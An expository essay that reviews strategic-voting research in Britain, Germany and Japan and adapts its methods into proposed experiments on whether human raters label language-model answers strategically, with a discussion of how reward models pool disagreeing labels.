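| Group | Cast the best insincere vote when it would help | Strategic responsiveness |
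| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 32% | 0.28 |
| 30 to 59 | 39% | 0.36 |
| 60 and over | 41% | 0.38 |
| Low income | 37% | 0.33 |
| Middle income | 37% | 0.34 |
| High income | 43% | 0.40 |
| Below A-level (school exams at 18) | 38% | 0.35 |
| A-level or equivalent | 37% | 0.33 |
| University degree | 41% | 0.37 |

The age gap in strategic voting was similar in all three elections, while the income gap varied more. Both are small compared with differences in turnout. Eggers and Vivyan estimate that departures from strategic voting waste about 3 more votes per 100 among the young than among the old, while turnout differed by about 34 percentage points between the same groups.

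### A missed incentive or a mistaken belief

Responsiveness measures behaviour against the real state of the race, as far as a model can reconstruct it, not against the voter's beliefs about it. If the Greens really had little chance, the hopeful Green would have a τ of 325, like the pro-Labour Green. Her vote would count as a failure to respond, although it was the best vote given her beliefs.

Eggers and Vivyan allow for this in their theory. A voter casts her best insincere vote when

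τ > b + ε,

where b is the benefit she gets from a sincere vote and ε is the amount by which she underestimates the gain from an insincere one. The benefit b might be the satisfaction of expressing her opinion, or a hope of helping her party at future elections. When a voter passes up a real gain, her vote alone cannot show whether b or ε was responsible.

They used other survey answers to try to explain the age and income gaps. People who agreed that a vote for a small party is wasted were more responsive, and controlling for such attitudes shrank the age gap considerably, but the income gap remained. Older voters therefore seem to care more about the immediate result, which is a difference in b. People who correctly predicted the local winner were also more responsive, which suggests that beliefs matter too, but differences in knowledge explained neither gap.

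Alvarez and Nagler doubt that such ratings measure sincere preferences at all. Eggers and Vivyan give the example of a voter who likes the Greens best but would rather have a Labour MP, because that does more to keep the Conservatives out of government. Their method treats her Labour vote as insincere, although she has voted for the candidate she most wants elected. The age and income gaps persisted when Eggers and Vivyan used ratings of party leaders instead, so the comparisons between groups may be more reliable than the level of responsiveness.

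### Two votes on the same ballot

Researchers can also learn about preferences from German elections, where each voter casts two votes at once. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines how many seats each party gets in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The candidate vote helps elect the representative for one of 299 districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins. Gschwend (2007) compares this to a natural experiment, since the same person votes under two sets of rules.

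A list vote for a small party counts towards its seats if the party gets at least 5% nationally, so most people have good reason to vote for the party they prefer. A candidate vote for someone with no chance of winning is wasted. Spenkuch therefore uses the list vote as a stand-in for preference, and checks how many of a party's supporters also vote for its candidate when she cannot win.

For example, suppose a Green candidate has no chance of winning her district, and the Greens get 10% of the list vote in one precinct and 20% in another. If all Green supporters voted sincerely, she would also get 10% and 20%, and if all voted strategically, she would get nothing. If 65% vote sincerely, she gets 6.5% and 13%. Her vote rises by 0.65 points for each extra point of list vote, so the slope of the line relating the two votes is the share of Green supporters who vote sincerely.

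The candidate may also have some personal appeal. If she attracts an extra 3% in both precincts, she gets 9.5% and 16%, but the slope is still 0.65. Spenkuch therefore fits

candidate's share = her personal appeal + λ × her party's list share + error,

where λ is the sincere share. He compares precincts within a district, so that the candidates and their chances stay the same.

He applied this to the federal elections of 2005 and 2009, using results from tens of thousands of precincts. His estimates of λ ranged from 0.61 to 0.66, depending on how he decided which candidates had no chance and how he allowed for their appeal. These estimates imply that about 35% of voters abandoned a favourite who could not win. More than fifty further estimates of this share, using other definitions of a hopeless candidate, ranged from 28% to 41%.

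### Whether the deserters were strategic

A slope below 1 shows that a candidate gets fewer votes than her party's popularity would suggest, but there could be other reasons for this. Supporters might dislike the candidate, or vote for whoever advertises most. Spenkuch made several checks:

- **Candidates with a real chance.** If list votes were a poor guide to preferences between candidates, the slope would be below 1 for everyone. For winners and runners-up it was 0.99.
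- **An acceptable alternative.** Voters were about three times as likely to desert a hopeless candidate when a candidate from an allied party was still in the race. This fits the formula, in which switching is worth more when the voter cares which of the leading candidates wins.
- **High stakes.** Desertion was more common in 2005, in an election that many Germans saw as critical, than in 2009.
- **Backing the winner.** People who enjoy voting for a winner should also desert a runner-up who is far behind. Voters did not do this. The formula explains why: a tie might be very unlikely, but if there is one, it will almost certainly involve the runner-up.

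Voters also seem to learn to vote strategically. In December 1990, two months after reunification, East Germans had only just begun to take part in free elections, and they were almost 16 percentage points less likely than West Germans to vote strategically. The gap had disappeared by 2005. Other things changed in East Germany over those years, but Spenkuch calculates that the rise in incomes was much too small to explain why the gap closed.

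The method depends most on people casting their list vote for the party they prefer. Spenkuch chose elections in which voters expected all five main parties to pass the 5% threshold, because in other years supporters of a large party might give their list vote to a smaller ally to help it into parliament. Lachance's *Campaign Effects on Strategic Voting for Minor Parties in Germany* studies this "coalition insurance" voting in the 2013 and 2017 elections. Spenkuch estimates that if one in ten list votes were strategic, his figure of 35% would be about 6 points too low.

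His method also uses vote totals, and Alvarez and Nagler warn against inferring individual behaviour from totals. If Green supporters were more loyal in strongly Green precincts, for instance, the slope would no longer equal the sincere share. That pattern should also curve the line relating the two votes, but Spenkuch found it nearly straight. This makes the average more credible, but the method still cannot identify which voters were strategic.

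### An election in which fewer votes won a seat

In most elections, a strategic voter's incentive changes only because a candidate falls behind. *Please Don't Vote for Me* (Spenkuch, 2012) describes a 2005 by-election in Dresden that gave one party's supporters a reason not to vote for it. A far-right candidate died eleven days before the federal election, so the district voted two weeks after the rest of the country, when everyone knew the other results.

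The reason was that Germany first divided each party's list seats among the states. If a party had won more districts in a state than its list seats there, it kept the extra ones. The Christian Democratic Union (CDU) had already won more districts in Saxony, Dresden's state, than its list votes entitled it to. More than about 41,000 list votes in the by-election would have raised that entitlement from 10 seats to 11 without giving the party another seat in Saxony. The additional list seat would have come from North Rhine-Westphalia, where the party needed it, so the CDU would have lost a seat by getting more votes.

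A well-informed CDU supporter would have given her candidate vote to the CDU and her list vote to another party. The CDU won the district and received 38,208 list votes there, compared with 49,638 in 2002. Its share of the list vote fell by 6.1 percentage points in the district between those elections and by 3.4 points in the rest of Saxony. By 2009 it had risen by 9.9 points in the district and 5.3 points elsewhere.

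Spenkuch estimates that the unusual incentives lowered the CDU's share of the list vote by 3.6 points and raised its share of the candidate vote by 4.9 points. The Free Democrats, its usual coalition partner, gained about 7 points of the list vote. The by-election took place on a holiday weekend, which might explain its low turnout, but a change in turnout or in the CDU's popularity would not easily move the party's two vote shares in opposite directions.

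In his later study, Spenkuch estimates that at least 9% of voters responded strategically. The true share could be much higher, since many people may not have understood the rules. But the Free Democrats had put up posters asking people to split their votes this way, so some of these voters may have followed the posters without working out the incentive themselves.

### Types of voter or degrees of incentive

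*Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) suggests that voters do not fall neatly into sincere and strategic types, so the 35% in the German results may not be a distinct group of strategic people. Spenkuch used the same electoral system to compare the pivotal-voter theory with the theory that people vote for their favourite because they enjoy expressing their support. Neither theory could explain the main features of the data.

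Spenkuch had already suggested an alternative in 2013. Perhaps everyone can vote strategically, but each person does so only when the benefit outweighs the discomfort of abandoning her favourite. The 35% would then be the share of people whose benefit was large enough in those elections, and it would change with the stakes. This fits the higher rate of desertion in 2005 and Eggers and Vivyan's finding that British voters respond more to larger incentives. They too conclude that sorting voters into types confuses a person's attitude to voting with the decisions she happens to face.

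### Working backwards from places

Survey answers and second votes are not always available. Kawai and Watanabe instead used a structural model, a full set of equations for what voters want and how they choose, and looked for the values of its unknowns that could have produced the election results. They applied it to Japan's 2005 general election. Most electoral districts contained several municipalities with separate vote counts, which let them estimate the share of strategic voters in three steps.

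Political scientists limit what a vote can mean by assuming that no voter, sincere or strategic, chooses the candidate she likes least. A strategic voter may still support her second choice.

**Political scientists compare votes across municipalities in the same district.** Kawai and Watanabe assume that everyone in a district has the same beliefs about which candidates might tie, because they see the same polls and news, so differences in votes between municipalities must come from differences in their residents and in what the candidates offer them.

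Suppose 30% of people in one town and 20% in another are over 65, and a party gets 2 points more in the older town. If all the party's supporters vote for it, being over 65 raises the chance of preferring it by 20 points. But if everyone thinks the party's candidate cannot win, only sincere supporters vote for her. If half of all voters are sincere, being over 65 must raise the chance of preferring the party by 40 points to produce the same 2-point gap.

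Political scientists compare similar municipalities in different districts. Take two equally liberal towns, one in a liberal district and the other in a conservative district where the liberal candidate cannot win. If everyone voted sincerely, the towns would vote alike. If the town in the conservative district gives more votes to a centrist, this is evidence that some of its voters are strategic.

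Kawai and Watanabe cannot observe voters' beliefs about which candidates are likely to tie, or determine them from the election results. They assume only that voters believe a candidate with more votes is at least as likely to tie with any given rival as a candidate with fewer votes. Many sets of beliefs fit this assumption, and each implies different preferences and a different share of strategic voters. They therefore report the full range of possible shares instead of a single figure.

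### Why most strategic votes are sincere

Kawai and Watanabe estimate that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters are strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those voters voted insincerely.

The two figures differ so much because a strategic voter nearly always votes for her favourite candidate if that candidate is one of the two leaders. Suppose 75 of 100 voters are strategic, and 94% of voters favour one of the two leaders. About 70 of the strategic voters can then support their favourite without wasting their vote. Only four or five favour a trailing candidate, and some of them will vote for that candidate anyway because they see little difference between the leaders. If three switch to a leader, 4% of the strategic voters have voted insincerely.

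Kawai and Watanabe point out that earlier research had measured insincere voting and called it strategic voting. Their estimate of insincere voting is similar to those earlier figures and to the estimate of about 2.19% for strategic voting in Spain in *Strategic Votes and Sincere Counterfactuals* (2017). That paper infers how strategic voters would have voted if they had been sincere.

The larger figure relies more heavily on the model. Nobody can tell from a vote for a leading candidate whether the voter considered the chance of a tie. Kawai and Watanabe infer strategic behaviour from places where it changes the result, and assume that voters are equally likely to be strategic whichever candidate they prefer. If supporters of small parties were unusually devoted or calculating, the estimate for everyone else would be wrong.

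The estimate also depends on dividing voters into types, and Spenkuch's later evidence counts against that division. The range of 63.4% to 84.9% covers uncertainty about voters' beliefs, but only within a model with two types of voter.

### What the methods have to assume

All these methods need a substitute for each voter's preferences and another for her beliefs.

| | Substitute for preferences | Substitute for beliefs | Main estimate |
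| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eggers and Vivyan, Britain | Ratings of parties | Chances calculated from the actual result and forecasting errors | Insincere voting is 35 points more common when it helps |
| Spenkuch, Germany | The list vote | An assumption that voters knew which candidates had no chance | About 35% desert a favourite who cannot win |
| Kawai and Watanabe, Japan | A formula using characteristics of voters and candidates | Any beliefs that put better-placed candidates ahead, if the whole district shares them | 63.4% to 84.9% are strategic |

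The two figures of 35 match by coincidence, since one is a difference between two rates and the other is a single rate. The higher figure for Japan does not show that Japanese voters are more strategic than Germans, because the methods would classify the same person differently. The anti-Labour Green stays with her party because she thinks it has a small chance and cares little which of the others wins. She is strategic under Kawai and Watanabe's definition. She would count as sincere in Spenkuch's model, where strategic voters never support a candidate who is out of the race. Eggers and Vivyan would not classify her, but would record that she had no incentive to switch and did not switch.

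Their estimates of the incentive also depend on how they measure dislike. In their 2010 draft, Kawai and Watanabe assume that a voter's loss grows with the square of her political distance from the winner. If a voter stands at 0 on a left–right scale and the two leading candidates stand at 6 and 9, her losses would be 36 and 81. She would then have a strong reason to vote for the candidate at 6 instead of a left-wing candidate with no real chance of winning. But if her dislike levels off with distance, she may find both leading candidates about equally bad and have almost no reason to switch.

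In a 2025 working paper, Conevska and Mutlu find that the second pattern matches observed behaviour better. Models in which losses grow ever faster with distance, such as squared distance, failed to predict how people voted or whether they abstained. A researcher who assumed squared distance could therefore mistake a strategic voter at the edge of the scale for a sincere one, because the voter would seem to be passing up a large gain.

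All of these methods have trouble with the hopeful Green voter, because her beliefs differ from her neighbours'. Spenkuch would count her as sincere. Eggers and Vivyan would record that she missed an opportunity to vote strategically. Kawai and Watanabe's model cannot represent her, since it gives everyone in a district the same beliefs. Eggers and Vivyan acknowledge that testing whether votes fit voters' own beliefs would require a different model of those beliefs. A researcher could start by asking her how likely she thought a Green win was.

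## Applying the voting tests to raters

A developer can ask raters about their beliefs, as a researcher could ask the hopeful Green voter. Unlike election researchers, a developer can also change what a vote is used for and see whether people vote differently. No published study appears to have tested whether raters label language models' answers sincerely or strategically, but each method used on voters could be adapted into an experiment on raters.

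### Asking for a preference and a forecast

Following the election surveys, a rating study could collect four things for each pair of answers:

- the label;
- the answer the rater would pick if only her own opinion counted;
- her estimate of what each answer would lead to, such as the chance that a repair goes wrong;
- the percentage of other raters she expects to choose each answer.

The developer could then judge each rater by her own beliefs, which Eggers and Vivyan could not do with voters. Suppose a project pays a bonus for agreeing with another rater. A rater has a reason to label against her preference only if she expects most of the others to disagree with her. If 30% of the raters who expect this label against their preference, and 5% of the rest do, insincere labelling is 25 percentage points more common among raters who have a reason to do it. A rater who wrongly thinks she is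 in the majority would correctly count as having no reason to switch.

Stated preferences are the weak point in applying these tests to raters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI models with what they reward, using PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for models' answers. People's stated priorities matched the qualities they saw in the answers they scored highly. But when those qualities were measured from the text itself, the match was close to zero on average. Requests about length were a better guide to how people scored length. A rating study should therefore ask about the two answers on the screen rather than about general priorities.

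Asking raters to explain a choice would be riskier still. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason.

Another problem is that the wording of a question can affect raters' answers. One experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* changed only the question put to raters, and in some settings this changed their labels. So a rater who answers "which answer is better?" and "which do you prefer?" differently is not necessarily being strategic. A developer could check for a wording effect by putting each question to a separate group.

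### Two labels for the same pair

German elections reveal strategic voting because the same person votes under two sets of rules. A developer could similarly collect two labels for the same pair of answers, a user-only label and a training label. In both cases, the developer would send the chosen answer to the person who asked. The developer would then delete the user-only label but use the training label to train a model.

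A rater has no reason to misreport a user-only label, because it affects only the choice between two answers. She still has a reason to read the answers, but she might not if the developer told her the label had no effect.

Let x be the share of raters who choose answer A when the label is user-only, and y the share who choose it when the label trains a model. Suppose a share λ of raters choose the same way in both cases, and the rest choose A with some fixed probability c whenever their label trains a model. Then

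y = λx + (1 − λ)c.

As in Spenkuch's study, the slope across many pairs is the share of people who ignore the strategic incentive. Spenkuch could set c to zero by assuming that strategic voters never support a hopeless candidate. Raters' choices include no equivalent of a hopeless candidate, and strategic raters might favour either answer, so the developer has to work out c from the line's intercept.

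The slope could also exceed 1 if raters exaggerate. Someone who chooses A 27% of the time on one pair and 73% of the time on another might choose it 0% and 100% of the time, respectively, once the labels train a model. Her slope would be about 2.2, so λ could no longer be interpreted as a share.

The order of the two labels matters because a rater who gives training labels first might keep labelling the same way afterwards, like the ultimatum game players Treiman and colleagues studied. This would hide the difference between the two labels. The developer could randomize the order and compare only the first labels, or use a separate group for each kind of label. If the same raters label each pair twice, the developer also needs a group that gives user-only labels both times, to see how often people change their minds for no strategic reason.

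### What a sincere label still contains

A developer could run this test perfectly and still miss the wary rater from the socket example. She picks the electrician whether or not her label trains a model, because she thinks the repair is dangerous. The developer would correctly class her as sincere, but her label would still depend on a belief that may be false.

In voting research, too, a sincere choice can reflect beliefs about outcomes as well as values. Spenkuch defines the preference behind a list vote as which party a person wants to win the next seat in parliament. He says in a footnote that this preference need not match her deep ideological convictions, because it already takes account of her expectations, such as which parties will form a coalition. A voter who likes the Greens' programme but thinks they would join a government she dislikes may sincerely vote for another party.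 Two voters with the same political goals can therefore cast different sincere votes if they expect different coalitions.

The voting tests therefore remove beliefs about what other voters will do, but not beliefs about what the candidates will do. A rater's beliefs about an answer's consequences correspond to those beliefs about candidates. To find them, a developer has to change what raters believe without changing their values, as the driving study tried to do with its videos.

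*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports the best-controlled example. In one experiment, the researchers showed raters the quantities that a preference model assumes they use, such as regret, and the raters' labels moved close to that model's predictions. The researchers could calculate these quantities because they had set the reward function themselves. A developer who wants to learn raters' values cannot calculate regret for them, but can supply facts that don't depend on values, such as how often people who follow a set of instructions succeed.

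### A two-by-two experiment

A developer can vary both the information and the stakes in the same experiment. Suppose 400 raters judge answers to four questions about household repairs, where a mistake could ruin a carpet but not hurt anyone. Answer A gives instructions and answer B says to wait for a plumber. The developer randomly assigns the raters to four groups of 100. Two groups first read an accurate report on how often the instructions work, and the other two do not. Within each pair, one group gives user-only labels and the other gives training labels.

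The results could fall into several patterns:

| Does the report change labels? | Does training change labels? | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Labels reflect values, or beliefs that the report failed to change |
| Yes | No | Labels are sincere but depend on beliefs about consequences |
| No | Yes | Some labels are strategic, or raters take more care when training a model |
| Yes | Yes | Both kinds of belief matter, or raters use the facts more when the stakes are higher |

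Asking raters afterwards how likely each repair is to go wrong would help with the first row. If their estimates are the same with and without the report, they did not believe it or did not read it.

The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of each group that chose the instructions.

| Repair (invented data) | No report, user-only | No report, training | Report, user-only | Report, training |
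| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dripping tap | 80 | 56 | 90 | 63 |
| Running toilet | 60 | 42 | 80 | 56 |
| Blocked sink | 40 | 28 | 60 | 42 |
| Leaking radiator | 20 | 14 | 50 | 35 |
| Average | 50 | 35 | 70 | 49 |

All four points in each half of the table lie on a straight line, so any two of them give the slope. Without the report it is

(56 − 14) / (80 − 20) = 42 / 60 = 0.70,

and with the report it is (63 − 35) / (90 − 50) = 28 / 40 = 0.70. Both lines pass through zero, since 14 − 0.70 × 20 = 0 and 35 − 0.70 × 50 = 0. So 70% of raters ignore the fact that their labels train a model, and the other 30% always choose the plumber when they do. Perhaps they worry, like the rater who thought about gas leaks, that the model will become too free with instructions.

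The report raises support for the instructions by 20 points when labels are user-only. This increase is the effect of beliefs about consequences on sincere labels, and the slope does not reveal it. When labels train a model, the report raises support by only 14 points. The slope suggests that the increase is smaller because the report can change only the labels of the 70% of raters who still judge each repair on its merits, and 70% of 20 is 14. This explanation is simpler than supposing that training makes raters pay less attention to facts.

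If the lines had started at 15 with the same slope, the remaining 30% would have chosen the instructions half the time. Careless raters would also do that, so a slope below 1 is better evidence of strategy when c is far from 50%.

Real results would be noisier. With 100 raters per group and every label treated as independent, the standard error of the slope without the report would be about 0.12. If the true slope were 0.70, the estimate would usually be distinguishable from 1, but it could easily be 0.5 or 0.9.

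The experiment also can't distinguish a strategic rater, who calculates the effect of her labels, from one who follows a rule such as "be careful when teaching a machine". To tell them apart, the developer needs to change raters' beliefs about other raters, because in the pivotal-voter formula only strategic voters care about how others vote. Kawai and Watanabe had to look for similar towns in districts with different electoral races, but a developer can truthfully tell some raters how an earlier group labelled the pairs. A strategic rater who learns that the others are already pushing the model towards caution has less reason to do so herself.

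This news should not affect user-only labels unless raters treat other people's choices as evidence about the repair. In that case, their estimates of what could go wrong should change too.

### The nearest experiments

The music-player study by Cen and colleagues varied both the information and the stakes. Everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same collection, whatever they clicked, so only the instructions differed. A rating study needs the same precaution. If raters saw answers from a model that was learning from their ratings, different groups would soon be judging different pairs.

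Of the 657 people in the final sample, those who heard that the algorithm mainly tracked listening time clicked "like" or "dislike" 3.0 fewer times than those who heard nothing about it. Those who expected recommendations clicked these buttons 3.6 more times than those who did not. They also made more use of the player's other controls, which the instructions never mentioned, so they were not just doing what the researchers seemed to want. A rating study could look for a similar sign in behavior its instructions don't mention, such as the time raters spend on each pair.

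Strategic users should respond more strongly to a description of the algorithm when they stand to gain from it. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no significant interaction of this kind. They suggest that participants already assumed from experience that "likes" were the best way to influence recommendations. Relying on that assumption looks more like habit than a calculation based on the description participants had just read.

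An interaction did appear in a laboratory experiment in which people's decisions about sharing money trained an algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* reports that telling people this training would affect future participants made them less selfish only when the algorithm's later decisions could also harm the people training it.

The same researchers varied how pivotal each person was. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), participants chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner. An algorithm trained on such choices then made one more division, which was worth half of the total pay.

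| Participant's share of the training data | Whose money the algorithm divided | Selfish choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Their own pair's | 70.3% |
| 100% | Another pair's | 70.9% |
| 50% | Their own pair's and another's | 77.3% |
| 1% | Their own pair's | 79.2% |

People with less influence chose more selfishly. Klockmann and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility rather than to money. People who trained an algorithm for another pair had nothing to gain from its decision, but they behaved like those who trained one for themselves. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) keep this conclusion in the published version.

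Each group had only about 30 decision-makers, and the researchers also paid each person for one of their 30 choices, picked at random, so any choice could directly affect that person's pay. Still, the result is a reason for caution in applying the pivotal-voter formula to raters. Under that formula, a voter's choice stays the same if every close finish becomes less likely by the same factor, but a rater who learns that her label is one of 50,000 might label differently because she feels less responsible for the model.

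Klockmann and colleagues also asked participants in three of the groups what they expected the algorithm to choose. People who expected selfish choices made more selfish choices themselves, except in the group that supplied 1% of the data, where the link was not significant. But people often assume others are like them, so selfish participants may have expected others to be selfish. A rating study should therefore both ask raters what they believe about other raters and vary those beliefs at random.

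The simplest test compares people who know they are training an AI with people who are not. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) did this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* with 213 players of the ultimatum game. Those who were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less out of $10, while the two groups treated higher offers alike. However, the training group saw a picture of a webcam to remind them that the AI was learning, so they may have felt watched. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives in this experiment or the later ones. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from their university, Kool says that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

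*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites this line of work as evidence that annotators often adjust their labels when they believe a system will learn from them. Participants in these experiments accepted or rejected money, so we don't yet know whether annotators do the same.

### Why consistency checks would miss a strategic rater

Developers can already check whether raters agree with themselves without knowing anything about the raters' beliefs. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four such tests. Temporal consistency means giving the same item a similar score on another day. Framing consistency means giving similar scores to the same content in different words, and order consistency means making the same choice when the options are swapped. Cross-item consistency means taking a similar position on different items that involve the same value.

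Ghafouri and colleagues use the results to sort responses into four types. In PRISM, some raters scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers classified 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
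| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, or of the rater's attention to it | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

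Ghafouri and colleagues included only cases where raters had contradicted themselves, so the last column does not show how rare genuine preferences are. They also report that inconsistent scores for generic content were always non-attitudes, but this follows largely from their definition of a non-attitude, which depends partly on whether the content gives any basis for a preference.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help dangerously raising a nuclear reactor's power and 0 to the same request in different words. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

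The more consistent half of the raters also scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues elsewhere describe this figure as how much filtering shifts the average rating. But if filtering means dropping the less consistent half, the average should move by only about half as much. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

A strategic rater could pass all four tests. Suppose she wants a very cautious model and so gives 100 to every prompt that is at all doubtful. Her scores will stay the same if she is asked again next week, or if the prompts are reworded or reordered, and her scores on related prompts will agree. An honest rater who finds the same prompts hard to judge will score them less consistently and do worse on the tests.

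Filtering could therefore increase the strategic rater's influence. Suppose nine honest raters give a prompt 50 on average, with some variation from day to day, and she always gives it 100. The average is 55. If the developer drops the five least consistent raters, the four remaining honest raters and the strategic one average 60.

Nothing suggests that the consistent raters in PluriHarms were strategic. Some of the 13.2 points may come from the scale itself, since a person whose scores are all close to 100 has little room to vary. But strategic raters could produce the same pattern, and the consistency tests could not distinguish them from non-strategic raters.

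Ghafouri and colleagues recognize a similar limitation. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent while judging something the developer did not ask about. They recommend other methods for such cases, including interviews with raters. To detect a strategic rater, the developer has to repeat the question with something relevant changed. Such a rater gives 100 every time her score trains a model, but might give 60 if the score decided only how to handle that one prompt.

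### Where raters differ from voters

Kawai and Watanabe could assume that voters in a district shared beliefs about the race, but raters have no polls to give them shared beliefs. Two raters on the same project may hold opposite beliefs about what the other raters prefer, so a developer cannot reasonably guess these beliefs without asking.

Raters also seldom know how the developer combines their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reproduces the introductory instructions from one set of rating studies. The instructions said that the researchers were studying better ways to evaluate AI-generated text and would not accept careless submissions, but did not explain how they would combine the judgments. A voter knows that the candidate with the most votes wins, but a rater with instructions like these would have to guess the rule before she could exploit it. The experiments above could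 therefore show little strategic rating among ordinary raters and much more among people who have read about reward models.

Raters also don't share a ballot, since each one judges only the items the developer assigns to her. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) explains how these assignments could steer a model even if every rater is honest. Someone who knows from past ratings which raters tend to find which answers unsafe can change the average that the model learns from by choosing who judges each answer. Labels on two pairs may then differ because different people judged them. A slope calculated from such data would mean little, so the developer should assign pairs at random.

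The greatest difference may be pay. Voters aren't paid for choosing one candidate over another, but a rater's income can depend on her labels, and she may never use the model trained on them. Liu and colleagues worry that unmonitored raters will answer at random to save effort, not that they will try to steer the model.

Evidence on how much pay matters is mixed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors, which reduced their workload. But offering a bonus to the best performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Attitudes to AI did seem to matter, since people who liked AI more left more of its errors uncorrected.

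A developer could add pay to the two-by-two experiment by offering half of each group a bonus for agreement, making eight groups. If training changes labels only in the groups without a bonus, raters may care about the model but not enough to give up the bonus for it.

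## What a reward model should learn from mixed labels

Experiments like these could show a developer how much raters' beliefs affect a dataset, but the developer would still have to decide what to do about it. If the developer does nothing, the reward model combines those beliefs with everything else that influenced the labels.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such influences hidden context, meaning information that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include the rater's identity, her random errors, and the standard she applied. A rater's beliefs about consequences also fit the definition, including the 5% and 20% risk estimates behind the confident and wary raters' labels.

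### How the pooling works

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose the dead socket example has a third answer, C, which tells the user to plug the appliance in elsewhere. Everyone values C at 2. Confident raters make up 60% of the group and wary raters 40%, and each rater always chooses the answer she scores higher.

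| Answer | Confident raters' score | Wary raters' score | Average score | Comparisons won | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: repair instructions | 7.5 | 0 | **4.5** | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B: wait for an electrician | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40% against A, 100% against C | **70%** |
| C: use another socket | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model rates B about 0.3 points above A, although A has the higher average score and would win a majority vote against either alternative. Beating C every time raises B's rating. If the developer had left out C, which is nobody's favourite, the reward model would have rated A above B.

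The Borda count also doesn't reflect how bad a rater expects an answer to be. The wary raters score A at 0 and rank it last. Their labels would be the same if they feared a house fire and scored A at −500.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking would match the ranking by average score if hidden context added the same kind of random variation to every answer. Beliefs about danger don't meet this condition because they change the score of the repair instructions but not the score of the answer recommending an electrician. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons alone.

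Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the result changes when each pair has only one recorded winner. This happens if a single rater judges each pair, or if the developer replaces several labels with the majority's choice. An answer that beats every other in the recorded comparisons then gets the highest score. Majority labels would therefore put A first in the socket example. But if one randomly chosen rater judges A against B, there is a 40% chance that she is wary and the recorded winner is B. Majority labels also follow the more common belief, whether or not it is true.

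### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. A second version gives a probability to each of a fixed list of scores. The spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so collecting more labels need not reduce it. In the socket example, the raters' scores for A have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.7. Their scores for B are all 4.

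The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The reward model's input didn't include which half a comparison came from. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves account for. The first version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value for the combined data showed that it contained a hidden difference in how raters chose.

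They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of these prompts. The second version of their method did so on 32% when they used its mean scores, but on only 13% when they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its score range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66% either way, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from penalizing answers with a wide range of scores.

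Applying the same caution to the socket example would mean choosing B, because 40% of raters score A at 0. That protects users if the wary raters are right about the risk, but if they are wrong, a minority's false belief keeps users from getting useful instructions.

### Disagreements that facts would settle

A spread of scores doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose everyone puts the risk of the repair at 5%, but 40% of raters value harm at −190 instead of −40. Those 40% would score A at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 190 = 0, just as the wary raters do, so the reward model would predict the same spread.

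The developer should respond differently in the two cases. If accident records show that 5% is correct, the wary raters will raise their score for A to 7.5. The raters who value harm at −190 already accept the 5% figure, so the records give them no reason to change their score. The developer has to decide how much weight to give their preferences.

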